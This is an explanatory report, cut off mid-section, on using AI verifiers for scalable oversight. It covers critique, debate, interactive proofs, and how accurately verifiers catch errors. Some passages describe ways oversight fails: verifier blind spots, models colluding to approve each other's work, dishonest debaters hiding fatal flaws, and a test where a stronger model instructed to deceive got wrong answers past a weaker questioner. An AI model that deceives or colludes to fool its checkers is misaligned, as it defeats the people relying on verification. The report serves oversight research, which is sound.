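# Using AI verifiers to extend the range of checkable AI outputs

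## What can AI verifiers add to what people can check?

An AI verifier is an AI system that judges whether an output is correct or acceptable, with or without giving reasons. The output usually comes from another AI system, the generator, and may be a proof, a piece of software, a medical answer or a research result. Interest in AI verifiers has grown because generators now produce more work than people have time to read. Research on AI verifiers is part of scalable oversight, a field that seeks ways for weaker judges, human or AI, to supervise stronger AI systems.

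Theoretical computer science is a recent example of a field producing papers faster than people can check them. A programme committee of 99 researchers selects the papers for the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee wrote that AI tools make it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the area. The 2025 and 2026 editions each drew about 800 submissions. For 2027 the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600, and STOC's public list shows 1,665. Not all of the extra work is poor. Feige (2026) observed in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that work done almost entirely by AI, and comparable to papers at the major conferences, is becoming more common.

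The committee's new rules, which it describes as experiments, limit each author to five submissions and end anonymity. All submissions are public, partly so that reviewers can give them to language models without breaching confidentiality. Reviewers may use the models to support their judgement, but not to replace it. Every paper also needs a video in which an author explains it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for 20 to 30 minutes, forbid an AI-generated presentation and let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

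The cap reduces reviewers' workload and the video tests whether authors understand their result, but only the permission to use language models adds capacity to check proofs. That capacity was already scarce before AI. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking a dense proof line by line can take a reviewer days, and that reviewers rarely check STOC proofs in full.

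One response to a surplus of this kind is to use advanced AI only where someone can check the result. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put the rule as a pair of inequalities. An AI system can safely take over a task $i$ if and only if

$$c_A(i) < w \quad \text{and} \quad c_H(i) < B.$$

Here $c_A(i)$ is the cost of automating the task, $w$ the wage of the person who would otherwise do it, $c_H(i)$ the cost of verifying the result, and $B$ the most that the user will spend on verification. Nobody has to understand how the system works if someone can afford to verify its output. As computing gets cheaper, more tasks satisfy the first inequality. The second depends on human time, how long the consequences take to show, and the supply of experienced people. If people do all the checking, a society that follows the rule therefore gives up a growing share of what AI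 could do for it, including correct proofs that nobody has time to read.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They propose that an independent auditor pick a piece of an AI company's work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they cannot, development of that piece would stop. Practice seems to be moving toward more reliance on AI instead. The paper quotes an OpenAI researcher, known by the pseudonym roon, who wrote that staff have no real choice but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first one produced.

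An AI verifier makes the second inequality easier to satisfy. In Catalini and colleagues' model, the cost of checking becomes the smaller of two quantities, the human cost and a constant divided by the available computing power, so more computing power brings more tasks within budget. But the inequality includes only the cost of a check, not its accuracy. Catalini and colleagues warn that if the generator and the verifier fail in the same ways, the share of work that appears verified can hold steady while the work itself drifts away from what people wanted.

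### What a verifier can get wrong

Suppose a generator answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Someone has established the correct verdict on each answer, called the ground truth, independently of the verifier. The verifier then judges all 100 answers without access to the ground truth.

| | Verifier passes | Verifier refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 5 | 15 | 20 |

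The verifier accepted 5 of the 20 wrong answers, a false-accept rate of 25%, and rejected 4 of the 80 correct answers, a false-reject rate of 5%. The user receives 81 answers, of which 76 (93.8%) are correct, compared with 80% without the verifier. The difference, 13.8 percentage points, is the verifier gain.

In general, if a share $p$ of the generator's answers is correct, $a$ is the false-accept rate and $r$ the false-reject rate, the correct share of the accepted answers is

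$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)\,a}.$$

This exceeds $p$ exactly when $a < 1 - r$, that is, when the verifier passes correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. Even a mediocre verifier can meet this condition on average.

However, averages don't show how often both systems fail on the same question, and these are the dangerous cases. Suppose the verifier answers the same 100 questions itself and also gets 20 wrong. If the two systems erred independently, they would both fail on about 4 questions. If they both fail on 10, their errors are correlated, meaning they coincide more often than the separate error rates predict. The verifier is badly placed to judge those 10 answers because it got the same questions wrong itself.

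Suppose also that the five false accepts all misuse the same theorem, while the verifier caught every other kind of error. Misuse of that theorem is a blind spot, a class of errors that a verifier always or almost always passes. Suppose a new batch has 80 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, all of which misuse the theorem. The verifier passes 96 answers, 76 of them correct. The share of correct answers falls slightly, from 80% in the full batch to 79.2% among those passed, yet the user probably trusts the passed answers more.

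Ground truth labelled by experts is expensive to produce. For *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), experts marked long solutions in fields such as medicine, mathematics and contract law as correct or flawed, and in most of the datasets they also recorded what the flaw was. This lets researchers score a model separately on whether its verdict is right and whether it found the actual error. The two scores can differ, since a verifier may reject a flawed proof because of a step that was fine. Its verdict counts as correct, but there is little reason to expect the verifier to be as lucky on harder problems.

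### Saving time and exceeding human judgement

A verifier could widen the range of checkable work in two ways. It could save time on work that people could judge if they had long enough, or it could judge work that no person can. Buck Shlegeris made this distinction in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), arguing that discussions of scalable oversight focus on actions too subtle for any human to understand, when the more central case is a large number of actions that people would eventually understand but that would take too many hours to review.

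When an AI system fixes a bug and submits the new code, a reviewer who studies the code base, the tests and the record of what the system did can tell whether the fix is good or opens a security hole. With thousands of fixes, the reviewer's labour limits how well each can be checked. The distinction between outputs that take too much labour to check and outputs that are too difficult to check blurs in extreme cases, because some actions are so subtle that checking one would use up a project's whole budget. Shlegeris expects early transformative systems, not much smarter than people, to pose mostly the problem of labour. Bodkin and colleagues likewise expect the volume of output to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to check.

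There is good evidence that AI verifiers can save people time. Google's Paper Assistant Tool divides a paper into segments, gives the harder ones more computing, has a separate AI reviewer check each segment against the full paper, and merges the reports. Jayaram and colleagues ran it on 26 papers in mathematics and computer science that contained 29 known errors in equations or proofs. It found 89.7% of them, against 55.2% for a single call to the same underlying model. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, offered the tool to authors before its 2026 deadline, and about 4,500 papers received feedback within roughly 30 minutes each. In surveys after this trial and one at STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, 35.4% of 733 ICML authors and 11.6% of 124 STOC authors reported that the tool had found a significant theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. *Gemini-backed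 Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) includes one STOC author's account of a simple bug that had gone unnoticed for months and made the proof entirely incorrect.

These figures are more informative about missed errors than about false alarms. Every paper in the test contained an error, so the test that produced the 89.7% figure could not measure a false-reject rate. Only 55.8% of the STOC respondents found the feedback mostly or entirely factual, and the tool sometimes marked a sound argument as wrong. Checking the issues it raises also takes time. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that raises ten issues per reading and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error. After ten readings, someone would have to check about 100 issues to find, on average, one critical error.

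None of this shows that a verifier can judge work that people cannot, because the evidence itself depends on human judgement. The 29 errors were known because the papers had been corrected or retracted, so the test contains only mistakes that people could recognise. In the conference trials, the papers' authors, who were experts in their subjects, separated the real problems from the spurious ones. Where no person can judge the work, nobody can compile the list of errors or overrule the verifier. The errors that remain there are the ones that look right to experts, and a verifier's high detection rate on errors that people can see is little evidence that it would catch those.

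*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., Anthropic, 2022) proposed studying tasks on which specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and current AI systems fail. In its first trial, people who could chat with an unreliable language model did substantially better on two question-answering tests than the model alone, and better than they did unaided. So AI help can improve a person's judgement, but the researchers knew it had done so here because specialists already had the answers.

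The forum post *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* raises a "chicken-and-egg" worry about relying on AI help to judge what people can't check alone: the argument that the assisted judgement is safe could become circular. It also suggests a more modest use of AI help, deploying a system only if unaided people and AI-assisted people both conclude that it is safe. That seems sensible to the extent that the unaided people are competent to judge.

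### Who checks whom

Proposals also differ in which model does the checking, and so in what they take for granted about competence and honesty.

A weaker trusted model can check a stronger generator. A trusted model is one that its users have grounds to believe will not deceive them, often because it is too weak to do so. But a weak model may also be unable to follow the generator's argument, in which case it will pass errors even if it is honest. The method therefore works only if checking an output is easier than producing it, or if the generator presents its work in a form that the weaker model can follow. Recchia and colleagues describe a version called the prover-verifier game, in which a powerful, untrusted prover has to justify its answer to a limited, trusted verifier. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) also analyses chains in which each model that passes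 oversight becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one.

Independent models of similar strength can check each other. Competence is less of a concern here, since a model that could have produced the work can presumably follow it, and users need not trust any single model. But the models must not fail on the same items or collude by approving each other's work without the required check. Developers can discourage collusion by setting the models against each other, so that one gains whatever the other loses. LessWrong's *Scalable Oversight* lists this among the standard approaches, but it does not help with errors that neither model can detect.

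Having a model check its own work is the simplest setup, but it relies most on the model's honesty, since a model that would deceive in an answer could also deceive in the review. A second look can catch errors that the model makes on one attempt and avoids on the next, but not errors it makes consistently. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) cites this limit against the hope of doing without human validation. Running two copies of one model, as roon describes, changes little, because both copies share the model's consistent errors, even though they may have different instructions and see different material.

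### Early proposals, 2016 to 2018

The idea of using AI verifiers is older than today's language models and began as a way to save time. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and colleagues imagined a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, its training would reward whatever would please a user who had spent a few hours inspecting the result. People don't have time to do this for every training example, so the robot has to learn from signals that are quick to check, such as visible dirt, with an occasional full inspection. They also suggested letting an AI agent do the checking, and thought it would have to be more powerful than the system it checked. They noted that even when several measures of success are used together, the same bad behaviour might score well on all of them.

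Three papers from 2018 addressed work that people cannot judge directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) distinguished tasks that people can do, tasks that they can only judge, such as a simulated robot's backflip, and tasks where a flaw may be too subtle for them to notice without help. For the third kind, it proposed having two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) built up a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier subproblems, and tested the method in simple algorithmic settings. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed using a user's feedback to learn what the user wants, then training an AI system to pursue it. In the recursive version, systems trained this way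 help the user evaluate the next one.

In their debate proposal, Irving and colleagues replaced the requirement that the checker be the stronger party with the claim that, in debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They offered some theoretical support for this claim and said that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

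## How can a weaker checker judge work it could not have produced?

A completed Sudoku grid takes a minute or two to check, even if filling it in took an hour. Every row, column and box must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once, so the checker makes 27 short inspections and doesn't need to know how the solver found the answer. Similarly, factoring 8,633 into two primes takes some trial and error, but confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication.

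Other work offers no such shortcut. To judge a three-year construction plan, a checker has to predict what each step will lead to, which is much of what the planner had to do. A program of 10,000 lines may fail on only one rare input. A reviewer who finds that input can prove the program wrong in seconds. Failing to find one doesn't prove the program right, because that requires ruling out failures on every input, which can take longer than writing the program again from scratch.

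Researchers disagree about how far the easy cases generalise. Leike and colleagues based their 2018 reward-modelling proposal on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. This assumption has some support from psychology. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites work by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber suggesting that people evaluate others' arguments better than they scrutinise their own.

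In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that the intuition that checking is easier than generating comes from NP, a class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify by definition. His counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Anyone can write one, but no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. Language models can also fail at checking where they succeed at generating. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Sinha and colleagues that models often fail to refute subtly wrong programs for problems that they can solve from scratch.

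A checker can partly avoid Wentworth's objection by accepting only programs that come with an argument for halting that it can follow. This raises the false-reject rate, since some good programs come with no such argument. Most methods for weaker checkers involve a similar tradeoff, because they require the generator or another AI system to supply something easier to check than the work itself.

### Critique

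A critic reads the output and points to a specific flaw, so the judge only has to confirm that the flaw is real. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule in which a speaker called Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. Searching a large schedule for clashes is slow, but comparing two entries takes seconds. The judge doesn't have to trust the critic, because it can check the two entries itself.

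In an early experiment in 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that critiques written by a language model helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. OpenAI's CriticGPT applied the idea to code in 2024, though the model also reported bugs that did not exist. Missed flaws are worse than false alarms, because work may still have flaws when a critic reports none.

More recent work requires less of the critic. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a strong model answer a question and then revise its answer after a weak model suggested a direction, such as checking a boundary case or a missing condition. The weak model did not have to solve the problem or say whether the answer was right. The researchers tested this on GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), IFEval (a test of following instructions) and 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics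 competition. They paired Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) with a version about a quarter of that size on the first two tests, and Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-1.7B on AIME.

| Test | One attempt, strong model alone | One attempt, with weak critic | Any of 16 attempts, strong model alone | Any of 16 attempts, with weak critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| IFEval | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |
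| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

On AIME, the weak model solved only 40% of the problems alone, yet its comments did not make the strong model perform worse. But the gains from a single attempt were small outside IFEval, with about three more questions solved on GPQA Diamond and two more on AIME. The figures for 16 attempts count a problem as solved if any answer was right, so a user would still need a way to identify the correct one.

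It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the critic. Jin and colleagues reran the Phi-4 tests with critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, where they could find them. On GPQA Diamond, this eliminated the benefit over 16 attempts, with a score of 83.3%. But on IFEval the strong model still reached 88.0%, so most of the gain there may have come from having a second try. The study didn't test the strong model revising its work without a critique, which would have helped separate the effect of the critique from the effect of a second try.

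Jin and colleagues then trained strong models to answer as they would have done after seeing a useful critique. On IFEval, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to as much as 68.7%. On 121 held-out science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The researchers kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct, which requires an answer key. The experiments show that weak feedback can improve a strong model's accuracy, but they don't show how to tell good feedback from bad when nobody knows the answer.

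### Dividing the work

A judge who can't follow a long argument may still be able to check one inference in it. The amplification method of Christiano and colleagues, which combines answers to easier questions, relies on this. In principle, many weak checkers could each check one small step and together cover work that none of them could follow as a whole.

But small error rates compound over a long argument. If an argument has 50 steps and checkers judge each step correctly 98% of the time, independently of each other, the chance that they judge all 50 correctly is only about 36%. Dividing an argument into steps can also hide a flaw. Two steps may each look sound but use the same word in different senses, and a checker who sees only one of them cannot notice the change in meaning.

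Zhang and colleagues describe experiments from 2020 in which Saunders and colleagues showed each judge only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### Debate

Debate also divides the work into steps, but the judge checks only a small part of it. One model defends an answer by splitting it into subclaims. Its opponent picks a subclaim to dispute, the defender splits that one further, and the process continues until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle. If each claim is split into ten and there are three levels of splitting, the lowest level has 1,000 claims, and the judge examines one of them. This is enough if the opponent knows where the flaw is and picks the subclaims that lead to it.

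Most experiments have compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer without an opponent. In the usual design, the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, and judges do better with debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) found that debate had an advantage of 4 to 10% for human judges assessing claims about COVID-19 and climate change.

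That comparison overstates debate's advantage, because a real AI system would normally argue for the answer it rates most likely to be correct. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested this more realistic setup, called open consultancy, with weak language models as judges. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary of the results, debate had no consistent advantage in overall accuracy. Judges did better with debate when the stronger model had chosen the wrong answer, and worse when it had chosen the right one. Debate might still be worth using where accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

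The studies also leave open why judges' accuracy might fall on harder questions. The debates may simply be harder to follow, or arguing for the truth may no longer give a debater an advantage. Recchia and colleagues designed *FindTheFlaws* partly to distinguish these cases, since debaters would be rewarded for lying only in the second.

A deeper problem arises when neither the judge nor the honest debater can find the flaw. In *Debate update* (2020), Beth Barnes reported that in trials with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, but neither debater knows which. The honest debater can only guess where to attack and will almost always pick a sound step. If the judge accepts arguments that survive, the dishonest debater wins, but a judge who rejects every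 long argument will also reject honest ones. Barnes thought this might be an important limitation for amplification as well as debate.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues changed the opponent's role. One model, the prover, still splits the claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. The prover must then choose a subclaim and say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the example with 1,000 steps, the estimator could give each step a probability of 99.9%. If the steps are independent, the whole argument then has only a 37% chance of being sound. A prover that can't locate the error will struggle to show that any particular estimate is wrong.

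If the estimator in the same example had said 99.99% for each step, the argument would have had a 90% chance of being sound. The conclusion depends on a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point per step, which nobody could estimate reliably. The protocol therefore needs an assumption called stability. *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, describes this as roughly the requirement that arguments not depend on arbitrarily small changes in the estimates. Without stability, an honest estimator can still defeat a false argument, but an honest prover may fail to establish a true one.

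The proof also requires the prover to know how to answer the claims correctly, and it describes ideal play, which training may not produce. It is not yet known how many real arguments meet its conditions. Irving wrote that the oversight experiments since the original paper had been too underpowered to detect the problem of hidden flaws, so their encouraging results are weak evidence about it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a plan for arguing that an AI system is safe, still lists a solution to this problem and good human input among the things that debate needs.

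### Challenging a prover

A checker can also do without a second debater and question the generator directly. The theory for this comes from interactive proofs, which computer scientists developed in the 1980s. A powerful prover makes a claim and a much weaker verifier issues challenges, often at random, then accepts or rejects. A good protocol has two properties. Completeness means that an honest prover can usually get a true claim accepted. Soundness means that a false claim is unlikely to pass whatever the prover does:

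$$\Pr[\text{verifier accepts } s \text{ from prover } P^*] \le \delta \quad \text{for every false claim } s \text{ and every strategy } P^*.$$

Soundness limits the prover's chance of getting any given false claim accepted, even if the prover knows the verifier's weaknesses and chooses its claims and arguments to exploit them. This is a much stronger requirement than a low false-accept rate on a test set, because a prover that targets a blind spot will succeed nearly every time, however low the average rate.

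*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends efficient protocols with a single prover to computations that can consult an outside source of answers, such as a person. Zhang and colleagues consider the case where a person is the verifier and sometimes makes mistakes. For each check they need two numbers. One is $q$, the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check properly. The other is $c$, the lowest chance that the person does carry it out properly. Even if every botched check passes, a false claim passes with probability at most

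$$\bar q = 1 - c\,(1-q).$$

The person starts with an evidence score of 1, divides it by $\bar q$ after each passed check, and rejects the claim at the first failure. They accept the claim if the score reaches at least $1/\delta$, which is 20 for a tolerated risk of 5%. If the claim is false, the expected score never rises, because the claim passes each check with probability at most $\bar q$. The score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair or losing game. A gambler who starts with one dollar has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. So the chance of accepting a false claim is at most $\delta$, even if the AI system adapts its answers as it goes.

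True claims also have a guaranteed minimum chance of acceptance. If the AI system answers each challenge adequately with probability at least $a$, and the claim needs $K$ checks, the person accepts it with probability at least $(ac)^K$. This minimum shrinks as the review gets longer. In one worked example, reviews of 2 to 11 checks kept false acceptances below 10% and false rejections below 20%, but longer reviews could not guarantee that false rejections would stay below 20%.

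Random checks give a useful guarantee only when each check has a reasonable chance of finding a flaw. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements and violates one of them. A random check has a 1% chance of finding the violation, so reducing the chance of missing it to 5% takes 299 checks, even if the person checking makes no mistakes. Checking every requirement once would take only 100, so random checking gives no advantage when the flaw affects a single requirement.

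Matrix multiplication allows a far better check. To test whether $AB = C$, the verifier picks a random column $r$ of zeros and ones and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. If $C$ has even one wrong entry, the two sides differ at least half the time, so a false product passes five checks with probability at most 1 in 32. Zhang and colleagues compared five of these checks with multiplying the matrices out in full, for the same total human effort. Their bound on false acceptance was 3.3% for the five checks and 6.2% for full multiplication, which is exact in theory but easier to get wrong. They assumed the human error rates, though, and full multiplication also met the 5% target when they assumed it was half as demanding. Nobody has yet measured how reliably people perform such checks.

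Most work that people want from AI is harder to check than matrix multiplication. When the verifier is a language model asking free-form questions, no bound on $q$ is available, and researchers can only test the verifier by trying to fool it. Zhang and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 the right answers to the GPQA Diamond questions and told it to defend wrong ones. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, could question it for up to 12 rounds and was not told about the instruction. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1%). When Sonnet was also told that its verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence, the number rose to 18 (9.1%), a difference that could easily be chance.

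Those rates are fairly low, but they cover only two ways of cheating, and a determined prover could try many more. Honest mistakes may also be harder to catch than deliberate lies. When Sonnet answered the same questions without being told to deceive, Haiku accepted 7 of its 47 wrong answers (14.9%) without a change, compared with 101 of its 151 right ones (66.9%). The wrong answers were probably concentrated on the hard questions, where Haiku was least able to help. On Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder, Haiku accepted 32.1% of Sonnet's wrong answers and only 25.0% of its right ones. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 questioned by Gemini 3.1 Pro, was better at separating right answers from wrong ones on that exam, with 36.9% of wrong answers accepted and 73.5% of right ones.

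### The person who receives the help

With any method in which a person makes the final decision, the result depends on how that person uses the AI's help. In Bowman and colleagues' 2022 trial, people helped by an unreliable model outscored both the model and unaided people. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reexamined the transcripts to find out why.

On the test of factual knowledge, longer conversations with the model were associated with worse answers. Participants took an average of 4.5 turns on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they did best when they didn't consult the model at all. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern, though a reading test did not. Harder questions probably prompt longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove that talking to the model did harm. But it fits the idea that people answered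 when they knew the answer and otherwise went along with the model, rather than catching its mistakes by cross-examining it.

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments using questions that few participants could answer unaided, on law, surgery and the artificial language Lojban. In both, the model was right 75% of the time. In the first, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5, and half of them also read the model's arguments for each of the two possible answers. Those who read the arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, so neither group beat the model. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, the arguments seemed to help when the model was wrong.

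In the main experiment, 106 paid freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each one, they saw an answer from GPT-4, knew such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. The guided group scored 73% and the other group 74%, which was not a significant difference.

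Participants in both groups became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Many took finding no contradiction as confirmation, and one wrote that since nothing disputed the AI's answer, it had to be correct. For the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its research suggestions would point a layperson in the right direction. A small comparison group of ten people who never saw an AI answer scored 73%, and two of them beat all 106 people in the main experiment.

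The participants were laypeople using simple methods and older models, and experts or a full debate might do better. Still, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method with human judges had beaten open consultancy with a frontier model.

People who deferred to the model whenever they were unsure would also score close to the model's own score. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 two-option questions and can only guess at the other 60. A model gets 30 of those 40 right and 45 of the 60. Alone, the person scores about 70 and the model 75. If the person answers the 40 and defers on the rest, the pair scores 85, which looks like successful oversight even though all 15 of the model's errors on the other 60 questions go unchallenged. With a stronger model that gets all 40 right and 54 of the 60, the pair scores 94, but so does the model alone. The person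 no longer corrects anything, because the model's six errors are all on questions where the person defers to it.

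## How accurately do AI verifiers catch errors?

People who can't judge an answer themselves need to know how likely it is to be correct if an AI verifier accepts it. That probability depends on how often the generator is right, as well as on the verifier. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the generator is right 70% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, the verifier accepts 665 of the 700 correct ones and 90 of the 300 wrong ones, so 88% of the accepted answers are correct. If the generator is right only 30% of the time, the same verifier accepts 285 correct answers and 210 wrong ones, so 58% of the accepted answers are correct.

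By Bayes' rule, the chance that an accepted answer is correct equals the chance that an answer is both correct and accepted, divided by the chance that it is accepted. The table gives the results for the same verifier with better and worse generators.

| Generator's answers that are correct | Answers the verifier accepts | Accepted answers that are correct | Verifier gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
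| 10% | 36.5% | 26.0% | 16.0 |
| 30% | 49.5% | 57.6% | 27.6 |
| 50% | 62.5% | 76.0% | 26.0 |
| 70% | 75.5% | 88.1% | 18.1 |
| 90% | 88.5% | 96.6% | 6.6 |

The gain is largest for a generator that is right a little over a third of the time, because a poor generator produces few correct answers to find and a good one produces few errors to remove. A small gain can still be worth having. With a generator that is right 99% of the time, this verifier adds only 0.7 percentage points, but it cuts the error rate among accepted answers from 1% to about 0.3%.

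It helps to restate the rule in terms of odds, where $p$ is again the share of the generator's answers that are correct, $a$ the false-accept rate and $r$ the false-reject rate:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted})}{\Pr(\text{wrong} \mid \text{accepted})} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-r}{a}.$$

This verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so a pass multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. Eliminating false rejections would raise the multiplier only to 3.3, while halving the false-accept rate would double it to 6.3. The false-accept rate therefore matters more than the false-rejection rate to a user who wants to trust the answers that pass. The multiplier can fall below one, as it did when Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam and accepted a larger share of Sonnet's wrong answers than of its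 right ones.

### What makes errors hard to catch

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that a verifier's accuracy changes as the generator improves, whereas the table assumes it stays the same. In the study, 15 language models checked one another's answers to 4,444 problems in mathematics, college-level knowledge and everyday-language reasoning. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each model attempted each problem 64 times, and the researchers used the average success rate across models to measure how easy the problem was. The verifiers had no answer key, and they wrote out their reasoning before judging each answer correct or incorrect.

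Harder problems mainly led verifiers to reject a larger share of correct answers. The share of wrong answers they caught showed no clear trend with difficulty. This is probably because verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare results, so they reject a correct answer when their own is wrong. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls in the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back, and the problem asks for the probability that the two bags end up matching. Bob's bag holds six balls when he picks, and the bags match if he picks either of the two that share a colour, so the answer is 1/3. GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected the correct answer of a far smaller model. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections contained a solving mistake like this one.

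Some of the other rejections may have been reasonable. Zhou and colleagues judged responses only by their final answers, so they would have counted it as a false rejection if a verifier objected to bad reasoning that happened to reach the correct answer.

A verifier that solves the problem itself and compares answers can do worse than chance. If it always picks a wrong option on a three-option question, it rejects every correct answer. It also accepts a wrong answer whenever the generator picked the same wrong option, which would happen half the time if the generator's wrong choices were random. Verifiers scored below chance on the hardest everyday-language reasoning problems, many of which had only a few options.

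Verifiers usually recognised correct answers whichever model wrote them, but they missed far more of the errors made by strong generators than by weak ones. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the mathematical errors made by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those made by Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, so the gap was not just due to strong models failing on harder problems.

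Weak models' wrong answers often contain visible errors, such as a contradiction, an arithmetic slip or a missing conclusion. When Llama-3.1-8B had to find the chance that two numbers drawn from the first six primes have an even sum, it wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B caught the contradiction. A strong model is more likely to overlook a case at the start and then reason consistently from there to a wrong conclusion. As generators got stronger, the share of wrong answers with visible errors fell.

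When the false-accept rate rises this much, it can remove most of the accuracy gained by using a verifier. Suppose Qwen2.5-72B passes 95% of correct answers from either generator. A pass then multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 3.0 if it came from Llama-3.1-8B and by 1.1 if it came from Qwen3-32B. If Qwen3-32B, the stronger generator, is right 90% of the time, 91.2% of its accepted answers are correct. That is a gain of about one percentage point, instead of the 6.6 in the table.

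Using a stronger verifier helps only partly. Zhou and colleagues scored verifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers they accept and the share of wrong answers they reject. Models that solved more problems were generally better at checking. This relationship was strongest on problems of medium difficulty, with a correlation above 0.9, but largely disappeared on hard ones. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%, where 50% is chance, and in the other two fields it barely improved with the verifier's ability. A model that can solve a problem can still miss a subtle mistake in another model's solution. On the easiest mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, yet their accuracy as verifiers differed by about 10 points.

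This explains why a weak verifier sometimes does almost as well as a strong one. GPT-4o had little advantage over Qwen2.5-7B on the easiest problems, on the hardest ones, or with strong generators. But neither verifier helped much in these cases, with gains of about 10 points at most. A user could save money there by choosing the smaller verifier, mainly because the larger one also adds little.

Verifiers helped most with generators of weak to medium strength. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points before GPT-4o checked their answers and by 2.5 points afterwards. This is useful for getting good results from cheaper models, but less encouraging for checking the output of the most capable systems, because the method worked best where a better generator was already available.

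The models in this study are well behind those of late 2026, so the exact rates are out of date. The two main patterns also held for a 235-billion-parameter model and for models that reason at length before giving a verdict. In experiments with newer models, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro question GPT-5.5 on Humanity's Last Exam, and a pass only doubled the odds that an answer was correct.

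### Combining weak verifiers

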